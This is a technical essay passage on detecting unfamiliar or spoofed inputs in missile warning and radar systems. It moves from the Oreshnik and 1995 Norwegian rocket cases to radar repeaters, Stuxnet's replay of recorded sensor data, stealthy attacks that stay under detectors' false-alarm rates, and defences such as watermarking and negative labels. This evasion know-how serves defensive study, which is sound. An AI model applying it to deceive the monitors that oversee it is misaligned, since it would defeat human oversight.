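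Even the official label on the older missile, the RS-26, is doubtful. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Russia probably developed it as an intermediate-range missile but called it intercontinental because the INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, was still in force. A training set that used the official label would have put the RS-26 in a class chosen partly for legal reasons.

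Russia fired Oreshnik again on 9 January 2026 at a site in the Lviv region, and on 24 May 2026 at Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv. As of 11 September, the total was still three uses, according to Mukhina's *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times* (2026). *Russia fires Oreshnik hypersonic missile at Ukraine* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that none of the three missiles carried a nuclear payload.

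### What Russia announced in advance

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice must give the planned date, launch area and impact area, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Arms Control and Disarmament Agreements* (2021). It doesn't have to describe the payload, so a country notified on time may still not know whether the missile is nuclear.

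Russia notified the United States before the strike on Dnipro, but Singh said only that the notice came "briefly before the launch". The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said it came 30 minutes before. In TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*, he argued that Russia had no duty to give notice, because Oreshnik is not intercontinental, and that an automatic system had sent the warning. In Meduza's *Russia hits gas field near Lviv in suspected Oreshnik ballistic missile strike* (2026), however, the arms control expert Pavel Podvig said that Moscow seemed to be fulfilling the 1988 agreement by giving such notices. If the agreement applied to the Dnipro strike, 30 minutes' notice was far too short.

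It is less clear what Russia announced before the later strikes. The US Embassy in Ukraine warned of a possible major air attack before the January strike, as American officials had before the strike on Dnipro, but analysts cited in The War Zone's *Russia's Oreshnik Intermediate-Range Ballistic Missile Used In Large-Scale Attack On Ukraine* disagreed about whether Russia had sent a notice. In May, President Zelenskyy warned Ukrainians of an Oreshnik strike some hours ahead, citing European and US intelligence, according to Michigan Public's *Russia pounds Kyiv in powerful drone and missile attack* (2026). That intelligence may have included a Russian notice, but the report does not mention one.

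### A research rocket that resembled a Trident

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian scientists and NASA launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the Northern Lights. Russian radars detected it, and Forden and colleagues conclude that the radars could not distinguish it from a Trident, the nuclear missile carried by US submarines.

They explain the resemblance stage by stage:

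1. The rocket dropped its first two stages too low for the radars to see.
2. The third stage burned out below the radar horizon, then coasted into view. It trailed the rest of the rocket at about the speed and distance at which a discarded first stage trails a Trident.
3. The fourth stage climbed at a speed and height similar to those of a Trident burning its second stage.
4. The rocket ejected its nosecone at about the height and speed at which a Trident does.

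Forden and colleagues are nearly certain that the radars' computers were programmed to raise an alarm when they recorded this pattern. Russia has never released the official details, so this account is an informed reconstruction. A novelty detector trained on known missiles would probably have accepted the rocket as a Trident for the same reasons. Missing a novelty usually leads people to underestimate a threat, but here it would have led them to mistake a harmless rocket for a nuclear missile.

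The rocket looked familiar when compared with missiles, but it was larger than any of the more than 600 rockets previously launched from Andøya. A detector that compared each launch with earlier ones from the same site might have flagged it. The alarm would have been correct that the rocket was new, but it still might have worried Russian officers, since a larger rocket from a research site is not clearly harmless.

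Norway had announced the launch in a letter of 21 December 1994, published by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2005). The letter gave a launch period of nearly four weeks and a landing area for each stage, the last about 1,800 km north of the launch site. It identified the Black Brant XII as a four-stage rocket but didn't mention that it was larger than usual. The alarm may have occurred because Russian officials lost the letter. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces also considers it quite possible that they registered it and expected another small rocket. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, writes that the information never reached the radar technicians.

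Experts disagree about how close the incident came to causing a war. Forden and colleagues treated it as evidence of a dangerously inadequate warning system. Russia Matters reports that several experts, including Forden's co-author Podvig, think people have seriously exaggerated the danger. The evidence that the rocket resembled a Trident is much better than the evidence of what Russian leaders nearly did.

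### Two payloads on the same missile

In the 2000s, the US government proposed replacing the nuclear warheads on some Trident missiles with conventional ones, so that it could hit distant targets within an hour. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Congress cut all funding for this Conventional Trident Modification in its budgets for 2007, 2008 and 2009. In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton (2020) warns that nuclear and conventional weapons are becoming harder to tell apart, especially before launch. Acton also describes the refusal to fund the Trident plan as a rare case of Congress blocking a weapon over the risk of escalation.

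The missile was not new, so a detector trained on Trident launches would have correctly accepted it. The nuclear and conventional versions would have launched from the same kind of submarine and used the same engines. A difference in payload weight could have changed the missile's speed slightly, but as in the rocket-stage example, ordinary variation might have hidden the change. The danger was that Russia or China would see a Trident and assume it was nuclear, as every Trident in service had been.

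A conventional Trident's path could have provided some reassurance. After a missile's engines stop, gravity largely determines where its warhead will land, so radar can predict the impact area. *Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (2011) argues that Russian and Chinese officials could therefore have judged quickly whether a conventional Trident was going to hit their territory. This would have been harder with the Conventional Strike Missile, a proposed rival that would have carried a glide vehicle.

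This argument assumes that the other country's warning system works. In 2000, Forden and colleagues judged that Russia could not detect a Trident attack launched from either the Atlantic or the Pacific. Knowing where the missile will land also wouldn't reveal what it carries, which matters if it is heading for an ally or a target near the border.

### A glider on an older booster

A hypersonic glide vehicle launches on a rocket, separates from it and then uses lift from the air to steer. CSIS reports that Russia planned to put its Avangard glider on the RS-26, but turned to other missiles, including the Soviet-era SS-19, after ending the RS-26 programme. There is no public evidence that Oreshnik can carry a glider.

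A detector trained on ordinary SS-19 launches would probably see a familiar missile while the engines burned. The glider becomes strange only when it leaves the path that gravity alone would give it. If lift produces a constant extra acceleration a, its distance from the predicted path after t seconds is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

Suppose a is 1 m/s², about a tenth of normal gravity, and the radar's error in comparing the two paths has a standard deviation of 1 km. A detector that accepts deviations of up to 1.96 km, and so keeps 95% of ordinary warheads, would then perform as follows:

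| Time since the glider began to use lift | Distance from predicted path | Chance that the detector accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.45 km | 93% |
| 60 seconds | 1.8 km | 56% |
| 90 seconds | 4.05 km | 2% |
| 120 seconds | 7.2 km | Almost zero |

A glider is therefore a near novelty at first and a far one two minutes later, but a radar can detect the change only if the glider is in view. At a height of 50 km, a glider comes into view only about 800 km away, and at 6 km/s it covers that distance in a little over two minutes. Even an entirely reliable alarm could leave almost no time to act, unless a satellite had already tracked the glider's own heat.

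### Type, payload and intent

These cases involve three separate questions: whether the type is new, whether the payload is different and whether the launch is hostile. The last column gives the score a detector trained on earlier missiles would probably assign while the engines were burning.

| Case | New type? | Different payload? | Hostile? | Early novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreshnik at Dnipro | Yes, derived from the RS-26 | Conventional, though the missile can carry nuclear warheads | Yes, towards Ukraine | Low, if it kept the RS-26's early stages |
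| Norwegian rocket | Yes, to a system that knew only missiles | Scientific instruments | No | Low |
| Conventional Trident, never deployed | No | Yes | Depends on the target | Low |
| Avangard on an SS-19 | The glider is new, the booster is not | Yes | Depends on the launch | Low, then high |

The early scores are all low, although the answers to the three questions differ. A novelty score measures only how unusual the sensor data is, which can be evidence of a new type. Neither a high nor a low score indicates the payload or anyone's intentions, because a new research rocket and a new nuclear missile can be equally unusual.

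Judging intent requires comparing how probable the evidence e would be in an attack and without one:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid e)}{P(\text{no attack}\mid e)} = \frac{P(e\mid\text{attack})}{P(e\mid\text{no attack})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})}$$

If a research rocket and an attacking Trident are equally likely to produce a given radar track, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the track leaves the odds of an attack unchanged. Other evidence can change them greatly. In 1995, Russia's satellites detected no launches from the US missile fields. If a real attack had only a 1% chance of involving no launches from those fields, and there were almost never launches from them otherwise, that observation alone would have cut the odds of an attack by a factor of about 100. Forden and colleagues think this is why Russian leaders concluded that the rocket was probably not the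 start of a coordinated attack.

The National Security Archive describes US satellites helping to distinguish tests from attacks by the number of launches and the missiles' paths. Such rules can mislead. The first two Oreshnik strikes reportedly came from Kapustin Yar, a Russian test range. A single missile launched from there looks like a test, and only its path towards a Ukrainian city would have shown that it was an attack.

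Determining the payload can take longer still, even with the impact site to examine. After the January 2026 strike, Ukrainian officials said the missile seemed to have carried inert warheads, but CSIS notes that the damage to concrete and forest fits several smaller submunitions.

### No data from the future

Yang, Yu and Desell point out that a dataset contains nothing that appears after its creation. More data of the same kind can't fill this gap. A larger sample would make an unfamiliar class less likely if engineers could draw it at random from everything a system will ever meet, but they can't sample what doesn't exist yet.

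The difference is easy to calculate. Suppose a missile type makes up a share q of all launches, and the training set has n launches drawn at random. The probability that the training set lacks this type and the next launch is one of them is

$$q(1-q)^n$$

If a missile type makes up 1% of launches and launches are independent, the probability that a new launch is of that type and the type is absent from the training data is 0.37% with 100 training launches and less than one in a million with 1,000. If the type first appears after the training data ends and then makes up 1% of launches, the probability is 1% regardless of the number of training launches.

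We can conclude from the argument that a gap exists, but not how soon it will matter. Countries introduce new missile types slowly, and engineers can update a dataset. A new type will not necessarily be hard to detect either, since a missile with an entirely new engine might stand out at once. Close relatives of known types are harder to detect, just as unseen car models were for a network trained on other cars. More of these may be coming, because Putin has said that Russia is developing other systems similar to Oreshnik, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

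### Tests and intelligence before first use

A new missile is rarely a complete surprise, because countries test missiles before using them and other countries watch the tests. Russia tested the RS-26 in the 2010s, and US officials identified it as the basis for Oreshnik on the day of Oreshnik's first strike, so they evidently already had useful information.

Test flights are less useful for training a detector if the missile is modified afterwards. Janes reported that Putin called the strike on Dnipro a "test". If that was the modified missile's first flight, any earlier recordings could only have been of related missiles. A few test flights may also be too few to train on. One image per vehicle was too few in Inkawhich's radar experiment, although missile tracks might need fewer examples than radar images do.

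The information also has to reach the people who need it. The United States could link Oreshnik to the RS-26 while Ukrainian officials still thought it was an intercontinental missile. Norway and its American partners notified thirty countries of the 1995 launch, but Russian radar operators did not know about it.

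## Spoofed signatures

Spoofing imitates what a sensor records of an object, rather than the object itself. A spoofer sends the sensor a false signal or puts false data into the computer that processes its readings. The spoofed signature makes an absent object appear or a present one look like something else. Dolan (2025), in *Like Moths to a False Flame*, similarly distinguishes physical deception, which uses decoys and false positions, from technical deception, which uses signals that mimic real targets. Armies often combine the two, as in the US exercise in Germany, which used inflatable guns and radio transmitters.

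### From imitation echoes to recorded data

The Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD), a small, expendable American aircraft that larger planes release in flight, produces a radar echo roughly like a combat aircraft's. *MALD/MALD-J*, a 2012 report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes it as replicating how fighters, attack aircraft and bombers appear to radar operators. The programme began in 1995, and according to DARPA's *Miniature Air-Launched Decoy*, the first version's electronics could simulate virtually any aircraft.

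MALD is partly a decoy and partly a spoof. It really is flying at the position and speed the radar measures, and only the type of aircraft is false, so a check on its motion would find little wrong.

Most of the public evidence that MALD works comes from its owner, the US military. DOT&E rated it effective for combat but complained that testers lacked access to ranges and to the kinds of radar it was meant to deceive. DOT&E's *MALD and MALD-J* (2017) reports that a version with a jammer had the desired effect on air defences, but the mission-level test was a simulation. Ukrainian aircraft have carried MALDs since 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy (MALD)*. Newdick and Rogoway's *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (21 September 2026) described wreckage in Iran as the clearest evidence yet that American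 forces were using the decoys there. Wreckage shows that a MALD flew, but not that any radar operator or program classified it as a bomber.

A radar repeater makes a closer copy by recording the radar's own pulse and sending it back. A radar works out range from the time τ between sending a pulse and receiving its echo:

$$R = \frac{c\,\tau}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light. An extra delay of one microsecond therefore makes a target appear 150 m farther away. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, trace modern repeaters to the 1990s, when digital memories became fast enough to replay radar signals almost perfectly. They model every echo, real or false, with one formula:

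$$A\,s(t-\tau)\,e^{j(2\pi f_D t+\varphi)}$$

Here s is the radar's pulse, A is the echo's strength, f_D is its shift in frequency, and φ is its phase. A false target differs from a real one only in the values of these four numbers, and a real aircraft could produce many of the same values.

Repeaters can fill a radar's display with false targets or draw a tracking radar away from a real one. Researchers have also inserted false objects into synthetic aperture radar images, the kind used in the vehicle tests. Calatrava and colleagues note that this is harder because the radar combines many pulses over a long time. Defense One found Chinese companies advertising generators of false targets and simulators that play back an opponent's radar and radio signals. DefenseScoop describes US Army tools that record a command post's emissions and rebroadcast them elsewhere.

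Spoofers can also falsify a position without imitating an object's echo. Counterfeit satellite-navigation signals make a receiver calculate the wrong place or time. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and a false broadcast can have the same format as a true one, so a program that reads only the message must judge it by its contents.

The closest copy is a recording of the sensor's own earlier output. In a replay attack, an intruder records genuine measurements and later feeds them into the processing chain in place of live ones. The recording has the right noise, units and quirks because it came from that same sensor.

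### Stuxnet's recorded readings

Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, is the best-known replay attack. According to *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of faults and attacks in computer-controlled machinery, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor data, then replayed it on the operators' screens while it made the motor drives spin the centrifuges at destructive speeds. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed up to about 1,000 centrifuges, mostly in late 2009 and early 2010.

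A Belarusian antivirus company, VirusBlokAda, found the program in June 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting, not by noticing the false readings. A detector that scored each reading separately would have found nothing unusual in them. But if a short recording repeats, its random noise repeats too, and a program that compared new readings with old ones could detect the repetition. *Systemization of Knowledge* therefore goes a little too far in arguing that only a monitor with physical access to the machines, measuring vibration for example, could have detected the difference between the reported and actual speeds.

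### Why no detector can separate identical distributions

The Stuxnet case is close to a general limit. Suppose genuine inputs and spoofed inputs follow exactly the same probability distribution, and a detector receives nothing except the input x. Whatever formula or network computes its score S(x), the scores of genuine and spoofed inputs then also have the same distribution. For every threshold λ,

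$$P(S(x)\ge\lambda \mid \text{spoofed}) = P(S(x)\ge\lambda \mid \text{genuine})$$

If spoofed inputs have the same distribution of scores as genuine ones, a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine inputs also accepts 95% of spoofed ones. Lowering the threshold catches more spoofs but falsely flags an equal share of genuine inputs.

AUROC must be 50%. Let S₁ be the score of a random spoofed input and S₀ that of a random genuine one, drawn independently. Counting ties as half,

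$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_1>S_0)+\tfrac12 P(S_1=S_0)$$

Because the two scores have the same distribution, exchanging them changes no probability, so P(S₁ > S₀) = P(S₀ > S₁). These two probabilities and the probability of a tie add up to one:

$$2P(S_1>S_0)+P(S_1=S_0)=1$$

Dividing by two gives an AUROC of exactly one half.

The proof uses no property of S, so it applies to a softmax score, the largest neural network and a human expert. More training data doesn't help, even with thousands of labelled spoofs, because there is no difference to learn. The likelihood ratio in the Neyman–Pearson lemma is 1 for every input, so no input is better evidence of spoofing than any other.

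Sanderink (2026) demonstrates the limit in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, a study of how to tell when a stock-ranking model has stopped working. A detector that pooled predicted errors over 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures had an AUROC of 95.5% when the pictures were damaged, but exactly 50% when only the labels changed. On stock data, pooled scores of this kind reached about 55%, while a monitor of the model's actual results reached 72% because it used new information rather than a better analysis of the same information.

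Control engineers use the same idea to define a perfectly hidden attack. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can flag it at a rate above the detector's false alarm rate. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) notes that attackers may not always be able to meet this standard, and instead considers attacks that every detector flags at a rate only slightly above its false alarm rate.

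### When the copy is almost perfect

A small difference between the distributions allows only slightly better detection. The total variation distance δ is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs:

$$\delta = \max_A \left| P_{\text{spoofed}}(A)-P_{\text{genuine}}(A) \right|$$

The inputs that a detector flags are one such set. Its detection rate therefore can't exceed its false-alarm rate by more than δ, a rule that *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies to machine-written text. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), on detecting generated images, gives the matching limit for AUROC:

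$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac12+\delta-\tfrac{\delta^2}{2}$$

Both limits hold for any kind of data:

| Distance δ | AUROC can't exceed | Miss rate at 95% retention can't fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 75.5% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 45% |

Real detectors may do worse. In the earlier example of a class shifted by one standard deviation, δ is 0.38, which would allow a miss rate as low as 57%, but the best possible test for that class missed 74%.

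Repeated measurements can reveal a difference that can't be seen in a single one. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) analyses how independent samples improve detection. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/δ², where δ is the size of the difference, so halving the difference requires about four times as many samples.

For example, suppose a repeater's flaw shifts one measurement of each pulse by 0.1 standard deviations. With limits of ±1.96, a detector flags 5.1% of the false pulses and 5% of the genuine ones, so it is useless. Averaging 1,000 independent pulses reduces the random variation by a factor of about 32. The same flaw then shifts the average by 3.2 of its standard deviations, and the detector catches 89% of such groups at the same false-alarm rate. However, a longer sequence gives no advantage if the whole sequence of false pulses has the same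 distribution as a genuine sequence.

### Finding flaws in the copy

The limiting argument depends on two conditions: the copy is statistically perfect, and the detector has no other information. Defenders can attack either one.

Real repeaters make small errors. *AWSPNet* (2025), a study of radar target recognition under jamming, points out that a repeater samples the pulse and rounds the values, which changes the pulse's spectrum. Calatrava and colleagues review several methods that look for such traces. Neural-network methods need a lot of training data, though, and may learn peculiarities of the simulation that produced it. Better electronics in the repeater also reduce the errors, so a detector that depends on them can become obsolete.

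### Comparing sensors

A second receiver in another place gives the spoofer another measurement to falsify. Suppose three radars stand in a line, 30 km apart, with an aircraft 40 km in front of the middle one. The true ranges are 50, 40 and 50 km. If a repeater on the aircraft adds 10 km to each, the radars measure 60, 50 and 60 km. The outer two ranges then place the aircraft about 52 km in front of the middle radar, but that radar measures 50 km, so no single position fits all three ranges even though each is ordinary on its own.

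The radars can also compare the echoes. A real aircraft reflects differently in different directions, so its echoes vary from one receiver to another, while a repeater's signals are often nearly the same at every receiver. Neither check is conclusive, and Calatrava and colleagues report that coordinated jammers can create false targets whose positions agree across several radars. One proposed answer is to add passive receivers, which are harder for the jammers to account for because they don't transmit.

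A different kind of sensor can help more, as heat sensing did with the decoy that matched a vehicle on camera. A MALD may return a radar echo like a bomber's, but a camera close enough to photograph it would show a much smaller aircraft. The extra sensor must be independent, because two displays that receive the same falsified data will show the same error.

### Checking motion over time

A series of measurements has to describe something that could physically happen. A radar can estimate an aircraft's speed towards or away from it in two ways, from the change in range between pulses and from the Doppler shift in the echo's frequency:

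$$f_D = \frac{2 v f_0}{c}$$

where v is the speed and f₀ the radar's frequency. At 10 GHz, an aircraft approaching at 300 m/s shifts the echo by 20 kHz. If the range shrinks by only 200 m each second, the two estimates disagree and at least one measurement is false. Some repeaters alter both delay and frequency, so agreement is weaker evidence of a real aircraft than disagreement is of a spoof.

Tracking programs can also reject paths that no aircraft could fly, and a ship whose reported position jumps 50 km in a minute is suspect for the same reason. These rules fail when their assumptions are wrong. Calatrava and colleagues discuss a tracker that treats the nearer of two echoes as real because repeaters usually add delay. The rule fails against a repeater that makes the false target appear closer than the real one. A patient spoofer can also keep the false path within normal limits, and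 a MALD's path is real because the decoy actually flies it.

### Checking where the data came from

A defender can build something into the signal that the spoofer doesn't know in advance, such as unpredictable changes in a radar's pulses. A repeater that answers with an earlier pulse then returns the wrong one, even if it copied that pulse perfectly. Calatrava and colleagues warn that varying the pulses can make the radar's own processing less accurate, and that advanced repeaters can exploit a pattern that is too regular.

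Control engineers use a similar method, called watermarking, to detect recorded sensor data passed off as live. They add a small random signal to the commands that drive a machine and check whether the sensors register its effect. A recording contains the effect of an old watermark instead of the current one, so the check can reveal it. Without a watermark, well-chosen recordings are statistically indistinguishable from live measurements, according to *DynaMark* (2025), which applies the method to machine tools.

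A simple model shows the gain. Suppose the watermark contributes random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each measurement, and ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1. The defender subtracts the expected effect, which leaves only noise, with a variance of 1. In replayed data, the old watermark remains and the subtraction adds the new one, so the variance is

$$1+0.5^2+0.5^2=1.5$$

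With a 5% false-alarm rate, a test of single measurements catches only 11% of replayed ones. A test that adds up the squares of 200 independent measurements catches about 99% of replayed recordings of that length. The drawback is that the machine receives slightly disturbed commands, which makes it perform worse. Much of the research that *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) reviews tries to reduce this loss.

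Cryptographic signatures solve a related problem for digital messages by letting a receiver check that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody altered it on the way. The message also needs a time stamp or counter, because an old message still has a valid signature if someone resends it. These checks don't show that the content is true, since a genuine radar that receives a false echo will also sign the false measurement.

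### Small changes aimed at one model

Spoofing and decoys present a classifier with false input, whereas adversarial attacks exploit the weaknesses of one model. If a repeater returns exactly the echo of a bomber, a classifier that labels the echo "bomber" has matched it to the correct signature, even though the echo didn't come from a bomber. An adversarially altered picture may still plainly show a truck, but the classifier mislabels it.

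Researchers have also fooled novelty detectors with adversarial changes too small for a person to notice. These changes can give a novel object an ordinary score or make a familiar one set off an alarm. A good result on unmodified novel images is therefore no evidence that a detector would withstand someone trying to evade it.

Altered inputs usually have a different distribution from genuine ones, so the limiting argument doesn't make this weakness permanent. A different detector might separate the two, and retraining or replacing the attacked model may help. These measures wouldn't help against a perfect spoof. An attacker who alters inputs usually needs some knowledge of the model or a similar one, while a spoofer needs to know the sensor. Defense One reports that a 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists adversarial attacks and data corruption among ways to disrupt an opponent's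 AI. This is evidence of military interest, but there appears to be no public record of an adversarial attack defeating a novelty detector in combat.

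## What helps a detector catch close novelties

Most remedies for close novelties give the detector information it didn't get from training on the known classes. This can be names or pictures of likely alternatives, a closer check within each known class, finer labels or another measurement. All of these have improved published scores, but someone has to supply the right information before the novelty appears, and an opponent can try to make that information out of date.

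### Naming likely alternatives

CLIP can classify pictures using only a list of names, because it turns pictures and names into feature vectors in the same space. It picks the name whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's vector. If the list also includes names of things outside the known classes, CLIP can match a novel picture to one of those instead.

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested CLIP with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novelty. With only the familiar class names, CLIP's AUROC was 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 class names raised it to 94.7%. With house numbers as the novelty, adding the word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%.

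In these tests, the researchers knew what the novelties would be. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, avoided this requirement with a method called NegLabel, which takes thousands of alternative names, or negative labels, from a large word collection. If t₁ to t_K are the known names and n₁ to n_M the negative ones, the score is

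$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{c} a(x,t_c)+\sum_{m} a(x,n_m)},\qquad a(x,t)=e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01}$$

where cos(x,t) is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the name's. The score is the share of the total similarity that belongs to known names, so a low value means novel.

NegLabel keeps the dictionary words that are least similar to the known names, which makes it weak against close novelties. One correct name affects the score far more than thousands of distant ones. Suppose a picture of a tayra has a cosine of 0.28 with the known name "weasel" and 0.15 with each of 5,000 unrelated words. If we ignore the other known names, the score is 0.99, and the detector accepts the tayra as familiar. If NegLabel's word list also contains "tayra", with a cosine of 0.30, the score drops to 0.12.

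Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much the choice of names matters, using the mislabelled pictures of Fi-ImageNet-1k and eight CLIP-type networks. They kept the networks and the known names fixed and changed the negative labels:

| Negative labels | Number | Average miss rate at 95% retention |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores for each network) | 0 | 77.8% |
| Dictionary words unlike the known classes | 5,000 | 74.6% |
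| Near siblings listed by a language model | About 19,600 | 58.6% |
| Dictionary words and near siblings | About 24,600 | 58.8% |
| The true names of the novel objects | 522 | 13.8% |

The near siblings came from asking the language model for 20 close relatives of each known class and removing any that were themselves known classes. These names beat the dictionary words on all eight networks, by 7 to 22 points. Adding the dictionary words to them made almost no difference on this set, although the combined list did best on some other sets, including NINCO.

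The method in the last row cannot be used in practice, because it requires knowing what the novelties are. But its results show that the networks' features could already separate most of these pictures from familiar ones, so the main obstacle was anticipating the novelties. That is less true of the weakest network, which still missed 33.6% with the true names, compared with 6.0% for the strongest. A real list would also have to contain each true name among thousands of similar wrong ones, so even a complete list might miss somewhat more than 13.8%.

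Not all newer methods use near names. *NegAS* (2026), a method for finding objects in pictures, also uses a language model to generate candidate names but keeps the ones least similar to the known classes. Near names do carry a risk, because some pictures of weasels will also match a name such as "tayra". But they still did much better in Rozumnyi and colleagues' test, where every list was set to accept 95% of familiar pictures.

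Analysts could easily list plausible relatives of a known tank or launcher, but the names help only if the network has learned what those vehicles look like, usually from captioned photographs. An ordinary radar classifier hasn't learned to connect names with radar echoes, and a missile that nobody has photographed may have a name but no known appearance.

### Multimodal models as judges

Multimodal language models, which accept pictures and text, could judge novelty more directly. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) tested this with two of them, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. With food photographs as the familiar data and far novelties, the approach lowered the FPR95 from 0.8–2.1% to 0.5–1.6%, depending on the settings. An earlier method that used a language model to list outlier names had already nearly solved this test, so the gain is weak evidence about close novelties.

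There appears to be no public test of a multimodal model on military decoys. Such a model might detect an implausible shadow or a missing cable that a standard classifier misses. Low-resolution video would still limit it, as it limits any detector.

### Training on examples from outside

Where names are no use, engineers can train on pictures of things outside the known classes. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual training loss:

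$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p(c\mid x)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on familiar inputs. The second is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all K known classes, so it penalises confidence on outside examples. With seven classes, the second term is 1.95 for an even spread and 3.96 when the classifier puts 94% on one class and 1% on each of the others. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term, and Inkawhich used λ = 0.5 in the radar experiment.

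On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure reached a near AUROC of 88.3%, compared with 80.3% for the softmax score, in large part because its outside examples resembled one of the near test sets. When Zhang and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and the other 800 as outside examples, the near AUROC rose only from 83.3% to 84.8%, and the far AUROC fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. They did not test outlier exposure on all 1,000 classes because they found it hard to collect outside pictures that didn't overlap with the test sets.

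Outside examples are also not enough if the method uses them badly. On CIFAR-100, three other methods trained with outside pictures had AUROCs of 77% to 81% on near-distribution novelties, at most slightly better than the plain softmax score.

The radar results have a similar limit, because Inkawhich's outside examples were mostly ships and helped far more in detecting handwritten digits than held-out vehicles. Training on ships evidently made the classifier less confident about inputs unlike any vehicle, but taught it very little about how one vehicle differs from another. It also lowered accuracy slightly, from 90.6% to 89.3% with all ten vehicles known and 25 images of each.

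### A few examples of the right kind

A handful of examples can be enough if they show the novelty itself. Fort and colleagues began with a transformer trained on ImageNet-21K and then on CIFAR-100. This alone raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 novelties from about 85%, the previous best, to 96%. They also tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 96%.

They then showed a simple classifier a few pictures from each CIFAR-10 class. One picture per class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.5%. But the test pictures came from the same ten classes, so these scores measure how well the classifier recognises novelties it has already seen. Lee and Kang found that other detectors that learned from novel data can lose much of such a gain when the novelty comes from a different dataset. The earlier training on ImageNet-21K had probably also included objects like those in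 CIFAR-10.

Fort and colleagues' experiment with bacteria is closer to the problem of new missile types, because it divided the classes by date. The familiar data was DNA from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the test novelties were 60 classes discovered after 2016. An earlier network had an AUROC of 64.8%. A transformer pretrained on unlabelled sequences, including some from bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, reached 77.5%. Adding a few labelled examples of the test classes raised the AUROC to about 88%, but nobody could have had those examples before the classes were discovered. Broad pretraining therefore helped somewhat in detecting classes discovered later, though much less than labelled examples of them did.

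When no examples exist, engineers can try to make them. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) creates artificial outliers from the familiar pictures. In a test where the novelties were aircraft similar to the familiar ones, training on these outliers raised the softmax score's AUROC from 80.5% to 86.2% and lowered its FPR95 from 63.8% to 53.0%. The method requires no advance knowledge of the new aircraft, but it helps only to the extent that the artificial differences resemble the real ones.

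### Checking within the predicted class

PLUS, the score that Shin and Kim add to existing detectors, requires no outside examples or names. It works in four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the familiar features. This small network learns 6,144 directions in feature space and rebuilds each feature vector from at most 32 of them.
2. For each known class, choose the 16 directions that are most active on average in its training pictures.
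3. Record the average position and the spread of the class's training pictures along those directions.
4. For a new input, measure its Mahalanobis distance from that average, using only the directions of the predicted class.

If z(x) is the feature vector scaled to unit length, ĉ the predicted class and Q the matrix that picks out its 16 directions, the measure is

$$d(x)=\big(Q_{\hat c}^\top z(x)-m_{\hat c}\big)^\top\,\Sigma_{\hat c}^{-1}\,\big(Q_{\hat c}^\top z(x)-m_{\hat c}\big)$$

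where m and Σ are the class's average and covariance within those directions. Shin and Kim put d(x) and the existing detector's score on a common scale, then add half of the first to the second.

Using fewer directions reduces the chance that irrelevant ones hide a difference. In the earlier example with 100 independent measurements, a detector that summed them all missed 71% of a class shifted by 4 on one of them. A detector that sums only 16 of them, including the shifted one, misses about 30%.

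The choice of directions is essential, as Shin and Kim showed by changing parts of the method on ResNet-50:

| Detector | Near AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ alone | 74.7% |
| With 16 random directions, each class's own spread | 74.5% |
| With each class's 16 most active directions, one shared spread | 74.8% |
| With each class's 16 most active directions and its own spread | 78.2% |

The full method gained 3.5 points here and 1.2 to 1.9 on the two standard transformers. Detectors that had been working badly gained the most. ASH on Swin-T, for example, rose from 46.5% to 70.8%, which is still below most of the others. Far performance mostly improved too, and no detector's average far AUROC fell by more than about one point on the three standard networks. The method also needs little compute, since training the autoencoder took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor.

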